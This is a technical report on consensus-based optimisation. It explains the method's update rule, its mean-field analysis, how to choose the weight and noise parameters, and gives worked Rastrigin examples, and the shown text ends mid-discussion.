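# Consensus-based optimisation: how agents that follow a weighted group average converge on a minimiser, and how they fail

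## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

Consensus-based optimisation (CBO) searches for the lowest point of a function by moving a group of candidate solutions, called agents. At every step, it computes an average of all the agents' positions, giving more weight to agents at lower function values. This average is the consensus point, c, the method's current estimate of the lowest point. Every agent then moves part of the way toward c and takes a random step, which tends to be larger the farther the agent is from c. This interaction is population-weighted because each agent responds to the whole group through c rather than to other agents individually.

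The method uses only function values, and mathematicians have proved that it finds the function's lowest point under suitable conditions. *Strong Global Convergence of the Consensus-Based Optimization Algorithm* (Bonandin, Riedl and Veneruso, 2025) lists applications including compressed sensing, training neural networks to classify images, and arranging qubits.

### The problem

The objective f takes a point x with d coordinates and returns a number. The task is to find the global minimiser x*, the point where f takes its lowest value. At a local minimiser, the value of f is lowest only among nearby points.

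Most optimisation methods follow the gradient, the vector of slopes, downhill. Sometimes there is no gradient to follow. The function may have kinks or jumps, or it may be a black box, such as a simulation that returns one number for each input and nothing else. And where a gradient does exist, it can lead to the wrong place. A one-dimensional version of the Rastrigin function, a standard test problem, shows how. Fornasier, Klock and Riedl (2021), in *Consensus-based optimization methods converge globally*, use it in the form

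f(x) = x² + 2.5(1 − cos 2πx).

The parabola x² has its minimum at 0, and the cosine term adds a ripple that vanishes at every whole number. The global minimiser is x* = 0, with f(0) = 0. The slope is 2x + 5π sin 2πx, which equals 4 at x = 2, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 moves from 2 to 1.96. The slope there is only about 0.014, and the next step covers roughly a ten-thousandth of a unit. Descent has settled at a local minimiser where f is about 3.92. To reach 0, it would have to climb over a hump of height 7.3 near x = 1.53 and another near x = 0.51, but it can only move downhill. The function has sixteen such local minimisers, eight on each side of 0.

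No method can solve every problem of this kind with few evaluations of f. In *From Consensus-Based Optimization to Evolution Strategies*, Fornasier, Huang and colleagues (2026) recall the classical result that, if all we know about f is that its steepness never exceeds L, guaranteeing an accuracy of ε takes on the order of (L/ε)^d evaluations in the worst case, where d is the number of coordinates. With L/ε = 10 and d = 20, that is 10²⁰ evaluations. Useful guarantees for CBO, or for any other method, therefore have to assume more about the shape of f.

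### Where the method came from

One source of consensus-based optimisation was the study of opinions, in which psychologists from the 1950s built mathematical models of groups whose members revise their views in response to one another's. Such groups can reach consensus, polarise or fragment. The other source was particle swarm optimisation, which began as a model of bird flocks and fish schools (Grassi and Pareschi, 2020, *From particle swarm optimization to consensus based optimization*). Each particle in a swarm has a velocity and a memory, and is pulled toward both the best position it has found and the best position any particle has found.

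René Pinnau, Claudia Totzeck, Oliver Tse and Stephan Martin brought the two together in *A Consensus-Based Model for Global Optimization and Its Mean-Field Limit* (2016). They dropped velocity and memory, and had agents pulled towards a weighted average of all agents instead of the single best one. The paper appeared in a journal in 2017, the year that later authors usually give for the method.

Consensus-based optimisation uses a weighted average instead of the single best agent so that the method can be analysed by letting the number of agents N go to infinity and studying the density of the crowd. A rule that follows the best agent prevents this. In a crowd of a million, that agent is one millionth of the whole and barely affects the density, yet it determines where all the others head. Removing it can make the target jump right across the search space. A small change in the density shifts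 a weighted average only a little, because the average depends on the whole crowd. Totzeck (2021), in the survey *Trends in Consensus-based optimization*, gives the same motive, which was to treat all agents alike, and adds a practical advantage. The work of computing one shared average grows in proportion to N, whereas it grows like N² in models where each agent responds separately to every other agent.

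The obstacle concerns one route to a proof, and there are others. Fornasier and colleagues point to a later variant that goes back to using the single best agent and has a direct guarantee for finitely many agents, provided the starting distribution already covers x*.

### The procedure

Before running the method, the user chooses the number of agents N, a weight parameter α, a pull strength λ, a noise strength σ and a time step h, all positive.

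1. Sample N starting positions independently from one distribution, for example uniformly from a box that seems likely to contain x*.
2. Evaluate f at every agent's position.
3. Give an agent at x the weight e^(−αf(x)). Add up all positions multiplied by their weights, and divide by the sum of the weights. The result is the consensus point c.
4. Move each agent toward c by the fraction λh of its distance from c.
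5. Add a random step to each agent, in proportion to the distance it had from c before the move.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, or until the agents lie close together.
7. Return c.

Steps 4 and 5 together form the update rule:

x ← x − λh(x − c) + σ√h |x − c| z

- x is the position of one agent, and the arrow means that the right-hand side replaces it.
- x − c is the displacement from the consensus point to the agent, and |x − c| is its length.
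- λ sets how fast agents close in on c. With λ = 1 and h = 0.1, an agent covers a tenth of its distance in one round.
- h is the amount of time that one round stands for.
- z is a list of d independent random numbers from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, fresh for each agent and each round.
- σ sets the size of the random steps relative to the distance from c.

The factor |x − c| makes the noise isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction. A common alternative, anisotropic noise, scales each coordinate separately.

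In one round on the Rastrigin example, three agents start at 2, 0.9 and −0.4, where f is 4, 1.29 and 4.68. With α = 1, the agent at 0.9 carries 91 per cent of the total weight, and c is 0.93, compared with a plain mean of 0.83. The agent at −0.4 is closest to the true minimiser but has the least weight because it is on the side of a hump. With λ = 1, σ = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the pull moves the agent at 2 to 1.89 and the noise adds 0.17 times z, so it typically lands between 1.72 and 2.06. The agent at 0.9 is so close to c that it typically moves by less than 0.01. Agents therefore search more widely the farther they are from c.

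The original model also had a switch on the pull. It multiplies the term λh(x − c) by a factor close to 1 if f is higher at the agent than at c, and close to 0 if f is lower at the agent, so that c does not pull an agent away from a better point. According to Totzeck, the switch was meant to make agents less likely to gather in local minima. It would change nothing in the three-agent round, because f(c) is about 1.12, which is lower than f at any of the agents.

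Without noise, the switch can make all the agents stop at separate places, if their values of f are equal and f is higher at c. Pinnau and colleagues saw this on a function with two valleys. With σ = 0, the agents came to rest at separate points where f was 9.896, although its lowest value is about 3.87. With σ = 0.7, they gathered near the global minimiser. (Their formula has an extra factor √2 in the noise, so this corresponds to about 0.99 in the notation used here.) Later simulations worked well without the switch, and *An Analytical Framework for a Consensus-Based Global Optimization Method* (Carrillo, Choi and colleagues, 2016) leaves it out of the analysis. Most work since then also omits it, and the update rule above is now standard.

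### Noise, distributions and infinitely many agents

The proofs mostly treat time as continuous, which explains the square root in the update. Brownian motion is a random path whose displacement over any stretch of time t has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance t, independently of what the path did before. Over one time step its displacement is thus √h times a standard normal number. Variances of independent steps add up. Cut one unit of time into 100 steps of h = 0.01, and each step has variance 0.01, for a total of 1. With h in place of √h the total would be 0.01, and it would shrink to nothing as the steps became finer. The square root keeps the overall amount of noise the same however finely one divides time. As h goes to 0 the update rule turns into a stochastic differential equation, an equation of motion with a random term:

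dx = −λ(x − c) dt + σ|x − c| dB,

where dB is the increment of a Brownian motion, a separate one for each agent.

With finitely many agents, their distribution simply places a share 1/N of the total at each position, like a histogram with very narrow bars. As N grows, the histogram comes to resemble a smooth density ρ(x), and the area under ρ between two points is the fraction of agents between them. The sums that define c become integrals:

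c = ∫ x e^(−αf(x)) ρ(x) dx / ∫ e^(−αf(x)) ρ(x) dx.

In this limit no single agent has any noticeable influence on c. By the law of large numbers the individual random steps average out, and c follows a definite path instead of a random one. Each agent still moves randomly, but independently of the others, since all it responds to is c. This is the mean-field limit. Probabilists call the approach to independence propagation of chaos. In one dimension the density obeys

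∂ρ/∂t = λ ∂/∂x[(x − c)ρ] + (σ²/2) ∂²/∂x²[(x − c)²ρ].

The λ term moves the density toward c, and the σ² term spreads it out, faster at points further from c. The equation is harder than it looks because c depends on ρ, but it replaces N coupled random equations with one deterministic equation.

Pinnau and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of the method with 100 agents and another 1,000 with 1,000 agents on the Ackley function, another test problem with many local minima. The agents' average distance from the minimiser fell along essentially the same curve in both cases, but it varied less from run to run with 1,000 agents.

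For several years the limit was assumed without a rigorous proof. The founding paper derived it informally, and Totzeck still listed a rigorous proof as open. Haug (2026), in *Quantitative Mean-Field Limits for Recent Variants of Consensus-Based Optimization*, describes the proofs that others later found. The first showed that the limit holds but gave no rate of convergence. The next gave a rate for runs in which the agents stay within bounds, which happens with high probability, and a later one removed that restriction. The proofs that give a rate compare each real agent with an idealised one that has the same starting point and noise but follows the limiting c. If the starting distribution has no heavy tails, the expected squared distance between the two is at most a constant divided by N over any fixed period.

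### Agreement and correctness

Whether the agents converge to a common point is a separate question from whether that point is the global minimiser. The literature calls convergence to a common point consensus; this report calls it agreement. Optimisation aims for agreement at the global minimiser, so the location matters more than it does in models of opinion, where Pinnau and colleagues remark that it is usually of secondary interest.

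Without noise, the agents converge on a single point for any objective f. Two agents at x and y are both pulled toward the same weighted average c, so subtracting their equations of motion cancels c, and the gap x − y shrinks like e^(−λt). Suppose that all agents in the Rastrigin example start between 1.6 and 2.4. Their weighted average always lies between the outermost agents, so without noise no agent ever leaves that interval. They quickly converge on a point where f is at least 3.92, whatever the value of α.

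Noise can move agents outside the interval, but it shrinks as they draw together. If all agents coincide at some point, the weighted average c is also that point, so both terms of the update are zero and the agents never move again. This can happen at any point of the search space, as Fornasier and colleagues stress, so a tight cluster is no evidence that the answer is right.

Two quantities separate the questions. Let m be the plain mean of the agents' positions. The spread is the average of |x − m|², and the error is the average of |x − x*|². They satisfy

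error = spread + |m − x*|².

The agents agree once their spread vanishes, but they are correct only if the error vanishes, which also makes the spread vanish. The spread and the error need not fall together. In their 2021 paper, Fornasier and colleagues ran 320,000 agents on the Rastrigin example from normal starting distributions centred at 1, 2, 3 and 4. The error fell exponentially from every start, but for the more distant starts the spread grew at first, so the agents were moving apart while getting closer to the answer. The spread can also vanish while the error does not. When Pinnau and colleagues ran 50 agents 500 times on a Rastrigin function with ripples four times as high, a few runs finished with c at a local minimiser next to the global one.

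The first convergence proof for the standard model followed the same division. Carrillo and colleagues worked in the mean-field limit and restricted the parameters and the starting distribution. They first showed that the agents gather exponentially fast at some point, which may depend on where they started. They then showed that this point is arbitrarily close to x* if α is large enough. The standard update uses f only in the weights, so only the weights can make the agents gather near x* rather than elsewhere.

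## Choosing the weights

The weight parameter α determines how strongly function values steer the group. Write x_i for the position of agent i, where i runs from 1 to N. Its weight is

w_i = e^(−αf(x_i)) / (e^(−αf(x_1)) + … + e^(−αf(x_N))),

and the consensus point is c = w_1x_1 + … + w_Nx_N. The weights are positive and add up to 1. At α = 0 each weight is 1/N, which makes c the plain mean. As α grows, agents with low values take over the average, and in the limit c is the position of the single best agent.

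### What α measures

Dividing one weight by another removes the sum they share:

w_i / w_j = e^(−α(f(x_i) − f(x_j))).

The agents' relative weights depend only on differences in f, and α sets how large a difference must be to affect them noticeably. An agent whose value is lower than another's by 1/α has about 2.7 times its weight, and one whose value is lower by 4.6/α has about 100 times its weight.

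The relative weights depend only on differences between values of f, so adding a constant to f changes nothing. Multiplying f by a positive constant k has the same effect as multiplying α by k. A user who switches a cost from euros to cents multiplies f by 100, and must divide α by 100 to get the same run. A value of α that worked on one problem is therefore no guide to another unless the two objectives vary by similar amounts. Replacing a positive f with its natural logarithm also changes the weights, although the minimiser stays the same. For example, the gaps between the values 1, 10 and 100 change from 9 and 90 to about 2.3 each.

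In physics, e^(−αf) is the Boltzmann weight of a state with energy f at temperature 1/α. Many papers therefore call α the inverse temperature and describe raising it during a run as cooling.

Evaluating the formula directly can fail when α is large, because double-precision arithmetic rounds e^(−y) to zero once y exceeds about 745. If α is 10,000 and the lowest value in the group is 0.5, every exponential becomes zero and the program divides zero by zero. Subtracting the lowest value in the group from all the values before exponentiating prevents this. The subtraction only adds a constant to f, so the weights stay the same, but the best agent now contributes e⁰ = 1 and the denominator is at least 1. *Consensus-Based Optimization on the Sphere* (2020), which adapts the method to searches over directions, does this in all its simulations, on the grounds that large α is essential for performance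 and makes the direct formula unstable. *MirrorCBO* (2025), a variant that uses ideas from the gradient method mirror descent, works with the logarithm of the sum of exponentials (LogSumExp). Standard routines for that function subtract the largest exponent first, which is equivalent.

### Four agents on the Rastrigin example

The one-dimensional Rastrigin function used earlier has its global minimiser at 0. For agents at 0.1, 1, 2 and −1.5, the function values are 0.4875, 1, 4 and 7.25. The table gives the consensus point for four choices of α.

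| α | Weights of the agents at 0.1, 1, 2, −1.5 | c | f(c) | Weighted average of f | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250 | 0.400 | 4.68 | 3.18 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.428, 0.367, 0.149, 0.056 | 0.623 | 4.67 | 1.58 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 0.614, 0.367, 0.018, 0.001 | 0.464 | 5.15 | 0.74 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 0.994, 0.006, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.105 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

Raising α from 0 makes the guess worse at first. The consensus point moves away from 0 until α is about 0.3, and stays farther from it than the plain mean until α passes 1.4. The agent at −1.5 has the highest function value, so it loses weight fastest, and it was the only one pulling the average to the left. In general, the rate at which c changes with α is minus the weighted covariance of position and function value. Here that covariance is −1.73 at α = 0, so c moves to the right.

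The weighted average of f falls as α increases whenever the agents' values of f differ, because its derivative with respect to α is minus the weighted variance of f, as Pinnau and colleagues computed. But f can still be high at the agents' weighted average position. At α = 1, the agents at 0.1 and 1 hold 98 per cent of the weight and sit in different valleys. Their average position is close to the top of the hump between them, where f is higher than at three of the four agents.

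The last column of the table is the effective number of agents,

1 / (w_1² + … + w_N²).

The effective number of agents equals k when k agents share the weight equally and the rest have none. It is therefore N when all weights are equal and 1 when one agent has all the weight. It is more useful than α because its meaning does not depend on the scale of f. However, it measures only how concentrated the weights are, so the consensus point can lie on a ridge even when the group is down to two effective agents.

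### The Laplace principle

The case for exponential weights rests on a classical fact about integrals. Let ρ be the distribution of the agents. The Laplace principle states that, as α goes to infinity,

−(1/α) log ∫ e^(−αf(x)) ρ(x) dx → the lowest value of f within reach of ρ.

A value is within reach here if agents occupy every neighbourhood, however small, of a point where f takes it. Call the lowest such value f₀. No exponential in the integral exceeds e^(−αf₀), so the left-hand side is at least f₀. For the other direction, pick a small tolerance ε and let p be the share of agents whose value is at most f₀ + ε. These agents alone contribute at least p·e^(−α(f₀+ε)) to the integral, so the left-hand side is at most

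f₀ + ε + (1/α) log(1/p).

The last term vanishes as α grows, for any p above zero, and ε can be as small as one likes.

With the four agents, the integral becomes the average of four exponentials. The expression is 1.39 at α = 1, 0.63 at α = 10 and 0.50 at α = 100. As α grows, it tends to 0.4875, the value of the best agent. The global minimum is 0, but no agent is at the point where it occurs.

The principle concerns values, whereas the method needs a position. Fornasier and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the two can come apart. If f has two minimisers with nearly equal values and half the agents surround each, c lies halfway between them, where f may be high. They therefore assume that the value of f limits how far away a point can be. Near x*,

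|x − x*| ≤ (f(x) − f(x*))^ν / η

for some positive constants ν and η, and farther away f stays above f(x*) by at least a fixed margin. The Rastrigin example satisfies the inequality everywhere with ν = 1/2 and η = 1, because f(x) is never less than x².

### How close c comes to the minimiser

Under that assumption they proved a version of the principle that holds for any given α and bounds the distance directly:

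|c − x*| ≤ (2Lr)^ν / η + (e^(−αLr) / s) · A.

- r is the radius of a ball around x*. It appears only in the analysis, and one may choose whichever r gives the best bound, as long as 2Lr does not exceed the fixed margin.
- L is a bound on the steepness of f inside the ball.
- s is the share of agents inside the ball.
- A is the agents' average distance from x*.

The proof compares agents close to x* with agents far from it. Adding a constant to f doesn't change the weights, so we can assume f(x*) = 0. Every agent in the ball has a value of at most Lr, so its exponential is at least e^(−αLr), and the group's average exponential is at least s·e^(−αLr). An agent counts as far if its distance from x* exceeds (2Lr)^ν/η. By the growth assumption, its value is at least 2Lr, so its exponential is at most e^(−2αLr). Dividing by the group average shows that the far agents together can shift c by at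 most e^(−αLr)·A/s. The remaining agents can shift it by at most (2Lr)^ν/η, since none of them is farther than that from x*.

A smaller ball reduces the error from near agents but increases the error from far agents, because Lr shrinks in the exponent and fewer agents lie inside the ball. Only a larger α can make up for both effects. Suppose a very large group evenly covers the interval from −1 to 7 on the Rastrigin example, so that s = r/4 and A = 3.125. At α = 100 the best radius is about 0.031, which gives an error of 0.44 from near agents and 0.03 from far agents. At α = 1,000 the best radius is about 0.011, and the errors are 0.156 and 0.006. This tenfold increase in α reduces the bound, which is the sum of the two errors, from 0.47 to 0.16, so gaining one decimal place of accuracy takes rather more than a hundredfold increase.

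These figures are pessimistic because the bound must hold for every objective with the same growth constants, including lopsided ones. Here the valley around 0 is symmetric, and the true consensus point is almost exactly 0 in both cases.

The required α depends on the share s only through its logarithm. If one of the N agents is in the ball, s is at least 1/N, and an α somewhat above log(N)/(Lr) is enough to make the far error small. The logarithm matters more in many dimensions, because the share of an evenly spread group in a small ball shrinks like r^d. Fornasier and colleagues used this to estimate informally that, for objectives that grow at least quadratically around x*, α has to be of order d·log(1/ε)/ε to reduce the mean squared error to about ε from an evenly spread start. If the start is concentrated around x*, the required α need not depend on d.

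When s is zero, the bound is infinite for every α. Without the agent at 0.1, the other three agents in the group of four, at 1, 2 and −1.5, give a consensus point between 0.5 and 1.09 for every α. This point tends to 1 as α grows, close to the local minimiser at 0.98. The weights only determine how much each agent's current position counts in the average. The average can still land on the minimiser by chance, as it does with two agents at −1 and 1, whose function values are equal and whose average is 0. But the function values did not guide it there, and a third agent would move the average away. The starting distribution and the noise have to bring agents into the neighbourhood of x*.

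### When α is too small

When α is small, agents in several valleys carry significant weight in the average, so c can lie on the ridge between them, as it does for the four agents at α = 1. All agents move toward that point. The noise may still carry some of them down into a good valley, but the pull toward c opposes that movement.

Even in a single valley, a moderate α leaves an error if the valley is lopsided. Suppose f rises with slope 1 to the right of its minimiser and slope 2 to the left, and agents evenly cover a wide interval around the minimiser. The weighted average then lies 1/(2α) to the right of the minimiser, because points on the gentler side get more weight. The error is 0.05 at α = 10 and 0.005 at α = 100.

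Guarantees for a fixed α reflect this bias. *MirrorCBO* proves exponential convergence up to a chosen accuracy and explains that the result cannot be expected to extend to infinite time, because with α fixed the agents concentrate near the minimiser rather than at it. In 2026, Fornasier and colleagues found a similar result for a variant whose noise never dies out. For each sufficiently large α, the distribution of agents settles around one centre, which tends to x* as α goes to infinity.

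A fixed α also has less effect on the weights as the agents draw together. If the group of four shrinks a hundredfold toward 0, to 0.001, 0.01, 0.02 and −0.015, their values of f differ by at most 0.02. At α = 1 all four then have nearly the same weight, the effective number is back at 4, and c is almost the plain mean, 0.004. Bringing the effective number down to 1.94, close to the original group's at α = 1, takes an α of 200. Bailo, Barbaro and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *CBX*, which describes two software packages for the method, that the consensus point is roughly the arithmetic mean when all the values are about equal. From then on the group contracts toward its current centre, and f has little further influence.

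### When α is too large

At the other extreme, the best agent has all the weight, and the positions of the others no longer affect c. If that agent is in a poor valley, the whole group heads there, even if many agents with slightly higher values surround a better valley.

A large α also makes the consensus point c sensitive to small changes. Suppose two agents are at −1 and 1, and f is 0.01 lower at 1. At α = 10, c is 0.05. If the agents then move slightly, so that f is 0.01 lower at the agent near −1, c moves to about −0.05. At α = 10,000, the same small change moves c from 1 to −1. Errors in the measured values of f can cause such jumps too.

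Large α also weakens the proofs. Many of them contain the factor e^(α(sup f − inf f)), where sup f and inf f are the highest and lowest values of f. Pinnau and colleagues use it to bound the squared distance between the plain mean and c by a multiple of the agents' spread. For a range of 6.76, the gap between the best and worst of the four agents, the factor is about 865 at α = 1 and 2 × 10²⁹ at α = 10. The actual ratio of squared distance to spread for these agents at α = 10 is 0.05. *Consensus-Based Optimization on the Sphere* attributes the exponential dependence in its own constants to a worst-case analysis. The gap between 0.05 and 10²⁹ suggests that such constants are a poor guide to an ordinary run, but they do affect how many agents a guarantee requires.

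In experiments, researchers have mostly found large values of α helpful. Fornasier and colleagues used α = 10¹⁵ in their 2021 simulations, a value that in effect selects the best agent. In *Discrete Consensus-Based Optimization*, Byeon, Ha and Won (2024) replaced the average with the best agent. They expected this to help because earlier work had found that larger α improves methods of this type, and they reported competitive results on neural network training, compressed sensing and portfolio optimisation. *MirrorCBO* also recommends switching to the best agent once α is very large, especially late in a run.

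When several agents share the lowest value, the replacement differs from the limit of the weighted average. The average tends to the mean of the tied agents' positions, whereas Byeon and colleagues pick the agent with the smallest index. For the agents at −1 and 1, the average tends to 0, while their rule gives −1 or 1, depending on the numbering. Ties are rare when f varies continuously, but common when it counts something, such as a classifier's errors.

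How fast the agents agree depends much less on α. *Exponential stability of finite-N consensus-based optimization* (2025) varied α in simulations averaged over 1,000 runs. Without noise, the agents approached agreement in nearly the same way for every value tried, as expected, because the weights then have no effect on how fast the gaps between agents close. The study concludes that the precise value of α has only a minor influence on convergence to a common point, but it did not examine whether that point was a good one. A user therefore cannot tune α by watching how quickly the agents gather.

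### Raising α during a run

A fixed α is likely to be too large early on or too small later, so most practical advice is to start low and increase it. A low α at the start keeps the weights nearly equal, which lets many agents influence the search, and a high α at the end makes up for the shrinking differences in f between agents. *A consensus-based global optimization method for high dimensional machine learning problems* (2019) recommended raising the weight parameter and lowering the noise strength σ over the iterations, by analogy with simulated annealing, a search method that accepts fewer uphill moves as its temperature falls. *Consensus-Based Optimization on the Sphere* also raises α, from a starting value to a preset maximum.

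The simplest schedule multiplies α by a constant factor in every round, and *MirrorCBO* uses it in most of its experiments. The factor needed to keep the weights equally uneven depends on how fast the group contracts. Near a smooth minimum, differences in f shrink like the square of the distances. With λ = 1, h = 0.1 and no noise, distances fall by 10 per cent a round and differences in f by 19 per cent, so α would have to rise by about 23 per cent a round. A rise of 5 per cent a round multiplies α by about 130 over 100 rounds, but the weights still level out. Noise slows the contraction and lowers the required factor.

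Another type of schedule fixes the effective number of agents and adjusts α to match. The user picks a target, say a tenth of the group, and in each round the program searches for the α that produces it. The derivative of the logarithm of the effective number is twice the weighted average of f at 2α minus twice the weighted average at α. Since the weighted average of f never rises with α, neither does the effective number. The program can therefore find α by bisection, with no new evaluations of f.

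For the group of four, a target of two agents gives α ≈ 0.91. If all the values of f were a hundred times larger, the rule would give α ≈ 0.0091 and the same consensus point. The rule therefore removes the problem of scale, and it also raises α automatically as the agents draw together. However, it does not distinguish good regions from bad ones. The consensus point at α = 0.91 is 0.48, almost on top of the hump, and the rule would sharpen the weights around a local minimiser just as it would around the global one. It can also fail to find a suitable α, because the effective number of agents cannot fall below the number tied for the lowest value.

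*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) uses this rule in a search for inputs that fool a trained model, without access to the model's internals. It sets a target fraction of 0.1 with 50 agents, which would give an effective number of five if the rule were applied to the whole group. But each step computes the consensus point from only ten agents drawn at random, so the best of the 50 is often left out of the average.

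According to *MirrorCBO*, all such schedules in the literature are heuristic, the best one is unknown, and convergence has not yet been proved for an α that grows without limit during the run. For a new problem, the user can at least set the scale of α before the first move, by using the starting group's values of f to compute the effective number that each candidate α would give.

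## Choosing the pull, the noise and the step size so that the agents agree

The weights determine where the consensus point c lies. Whether the agents gather around it depends on the pull λ, the noise strength σ and the time step h. These three numbers enter the update rule only through λh and σ√h, so the user has only two independent choices. Doubling λ, multiplying σ by √2 and halving h leaves the update unchanged, although each round then represents half as much time. Many experiments therefore set λ = 1 and vary only σ and h.

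### The squared distance after one round

Suppose first that c stays where it is, and write y = x − c for an agent's displacement from it. With isotropic noise, one round turns y into

(1 − λh)y + σ√h |y| z.

The squared length of this vector is

(1 − λh)²|y|² + 2(1 − λh)σ√h |y| (y·z) + σ²h |y|²|z|².

The middle term averages to zero, because z is as likely to point one way as the other. In the last term, |z|² is a sum of d squared standard normal numbers, each with mean 1, so its average is d. Each round therefore multiplies the mean squared distance by

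(1 − λh)² + dσ²h.

With anisotropic noise, coordinate k of the displacement becomes (1 − λh + σ√h z_k)y_k, and its mean square changes by the factor

(1 − λh)² + σ²h.

The factor is the same for every coordinate, so it also applies to the whole squared distance, and d no longer appears.

The agents close in on c, in the mean-square sense, when the factor is below 1. For isotropic noise, expanding the square and dividing by h turns this into λ²h < 2λ − dσ². The left side is positive, so two conditions follow:

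2λ > dσ² and h < (2λ − dσ²)/λ².

For anisotropic noise, the conditions become 2λ > σ² and h < (2λ − σ²)/λ². The table gives the values for λ = 1, σ = 0.5 and h = 0.1.

| Dimensions | Isotropic factor | Upper limit on h, isotropic | Anisotropic factor | Upper limit on h, anisotropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.835 | 1.75 | 0.835 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.885 | 1.25 | 0.835 | 1.75 |
| 7 | 0.985 | 0.25 | 0.835 | 1.75 |
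| 10 | 1.06 | none | 0.835 | 1.75 |

In three dimensions, isotropic noise needs 38 rounds to reduce the mean squared distance a hundredfold, and anisotropic noise needs 26. In ten dimensions with isotropic noise, the mean squared distance grows by 6 per cent a round, or about 340-fold in 100 rounds. A smaller h cannot stop this growth, because dσ² is 2.5 and 2λ is only 2. Stopping it requires lowering σ below 0.447 or raising λ above 1.25.

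The factor is smallest when h is half its upper limit. In three dimensions that is h = 0.625, where the factor is 0.61. But the fastest contraction is rarely the best choice, because a group that contracts in a few rounds evaluates f at few points.

### One round with numbers

Take a two-dimensional Rastrigin function, the sum of the earlier one-dimensional function over both coordinates. At whole numbers f is just the sum of squares. Three agents start at (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, −1), where f is 1, 2 and 2. With α = 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, each extra unit of f halves the weight, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The consensus point is

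c = 0.5·(1, 0) + 0.25·(−1, 1) + 0.25·(1, −1) = (0.5, 0).

With λ = 1, σ = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the pull removes a tenth of each displacement, and σ√h is 0.158. The table shows one possible draw of z for each agent and the resulting positions under both kinds of noise.

| Agent | Start | x − c | z | After a round, isotropic | After a round, anisotropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.8, −1.2) | (1.013, −0.095) | (1.013, 0) |
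| B | (−1, 1) | (−1.5, 1) | (0.2, −1.0) | (−0.793, 0.615) | (−0.897, 0.742) |
| C | (1, −1) | (0.5, −1) | (1.5, −0.6) | (1.215, −1.006) | (1.069, −0.805) |

Agent B is 1.803 away from c. The pull takes it to (−0.85, 0.9). Isotropic noise then multiplies z by 0.158 × 1.803 = 0.285 and adds the result, (0.057, −0.285). Anisotropic noise instead multiplies each coordinate of z by 0.158 and by the displacement in that coordinate, −1.5 or 1, and adds (−0.047, −0.158).

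The mean squared distance from c starts at 1.58. It falls to 1.28 with isotropic noise and 1.25 with anisotropic noise, which are 0.81 and 0.79 times the starting value. The formulas give average factors of 0.86 and 0.835 over all draws, so this draw reduced the distance slightly more than average.

### What a typical agent does

The mean squared distance can mislead, because a few agents that wander far away can dominate it. The logarithm of the squared distance gives a better picture of the rest. For small h, one round with isotropic noise multiplies the squared distance by roughly

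1 − 2λh + dσ²h + 2σ√h z₁,

where z₁ is the part of z that points along the line from c to the agent. The logarithm of 1 + u is about u − u²/2. Here u² averages about 4σ²h, so the logarithm changes by an average of −2λh + dσ²h − 2σ²h. In continuous time it therefore drifts at the rate

−2λ + (d − 2)σ²,

whereas the mean squared distance grows or shrinks at the rate −2λ + dσ². The typical agent, meaning the median one, contracts faster than the mean square suggests, and the difference is always 2σ².

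The factor d − 2 comes from geometry. Noise along the line to c raises and lowers the distance by equal proportions, which shrinks it overall because a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent. This contributes −σ² to the drift. Noise at right angles to the line can only lengthen the distance, by Pythagoras, and each of the d − 1 perpendicular directions contributes +σ². In one dimension there are no perpendicular directions, so more noise makes a typical agent approach c faster. With λ = 1, the drift is −2 without noise, −2.25 at σ = 0.5 and −6 at σ = 2. In two dimensions the noise has no effect on the drift, and in three or more it slows the approach.

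In nine dimensions with λ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the logarithm of the squared distance from c changes at an average rate of −0.25, while the mean squared distance grows at a rate of 0.25. By time 20, the median squared distance has fallen to 0.7 per cent of its initial value, but the mean has grown by a factor of 148. About 13 per cent of agents are farther from c than when they started. Half of the mean comes from roughly four agents in a million, whose squared distances have grown by a factor of more than three million. A run with 100 agents will almost never include one of these, so the group would appear to contract.

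The condition 2λ > dσ² is therefore stricter than most runs need. It is useful in proofs because means are easy to calculate from one round to the next. When h is small, a typical agent approaches a fixed c if 2λ > (d − 2)σ². If only this weaker condition holds, an occasional agent will be thrown far away.

### Noise that acts on each coordinate

Under anisotropic noise, each coordinate behaves like a one-dimensional problem. With c fixed and time continuous, the displacement in coordinate k is

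y_k(t) = y_k(0) · exp(−(λ + σ²/2)t + σB_k(t)),

where B_k is a Brownian motion. An exponential is always positive, so y_k never changes sign. An agent that starts to the left of c in some coordinate stays to its left, however strong the noise. In the two-dimensional example, B would remain in the quadrant above and to the left of c for as long as c stayed at (0.5, 0).

A discrete step can carry an agent across c in coordinate k only if 1 − λh + σ√h z_k is negative. With the values used here, z_k would have to be below −5.7, which happens about six times in a billion draws. In practice, agents change sides because c moves past them. With isotropic noise in two or more dimensions, agents can cross more easily, because an agent displaced from c in one coordinate also receives noise in the others.

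Anisotropic noise in a coordinate also vanishes when the agent matches c in that coordinate. Agent A's second coordinate equals that of c, so anisotropic noise leaves it at 0, while isotropic noise moves it to −0.095. If all agents have the same value in some coordinate, their average c has it too, and no agent ever leaves that value. The starting distribution must therefore spread the agents in every coordinate.

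*A consensus-based global optimization method for high dimensional machine learning problems* proposed anisotropic noise so that the conditions on λ and σ would not tighten as d grows. Part of this gain comes from how σ is scaled. The squares of the coordinate displacements add up to |x − c|², so anisotropic noise has a total variance of σ²h|x − c|² in any dimension, compared with dσ²h|x − c|² for isotropic noise. Dividing an isotropic σ by √d makes the two totals equal, and with them the mean-square factors. The remaining difference is that isotropic noise is spread evenly over all coordinates, while anisotropic noise is concentrated in those where the agent is still far from c.

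### When the consensus point moves

In a real run, c changes every round. After the isotropic round in the example, the weights become 0.87, 0.02 and 0.11, and c moves from (0.5, 0) to about (1.01, −0.18). The mean squared distance from the new c is 1.53, only slightly less than the original 1.58. We therefore cannot conclude that the agents agree from the contraction factor for a fixed c alone.

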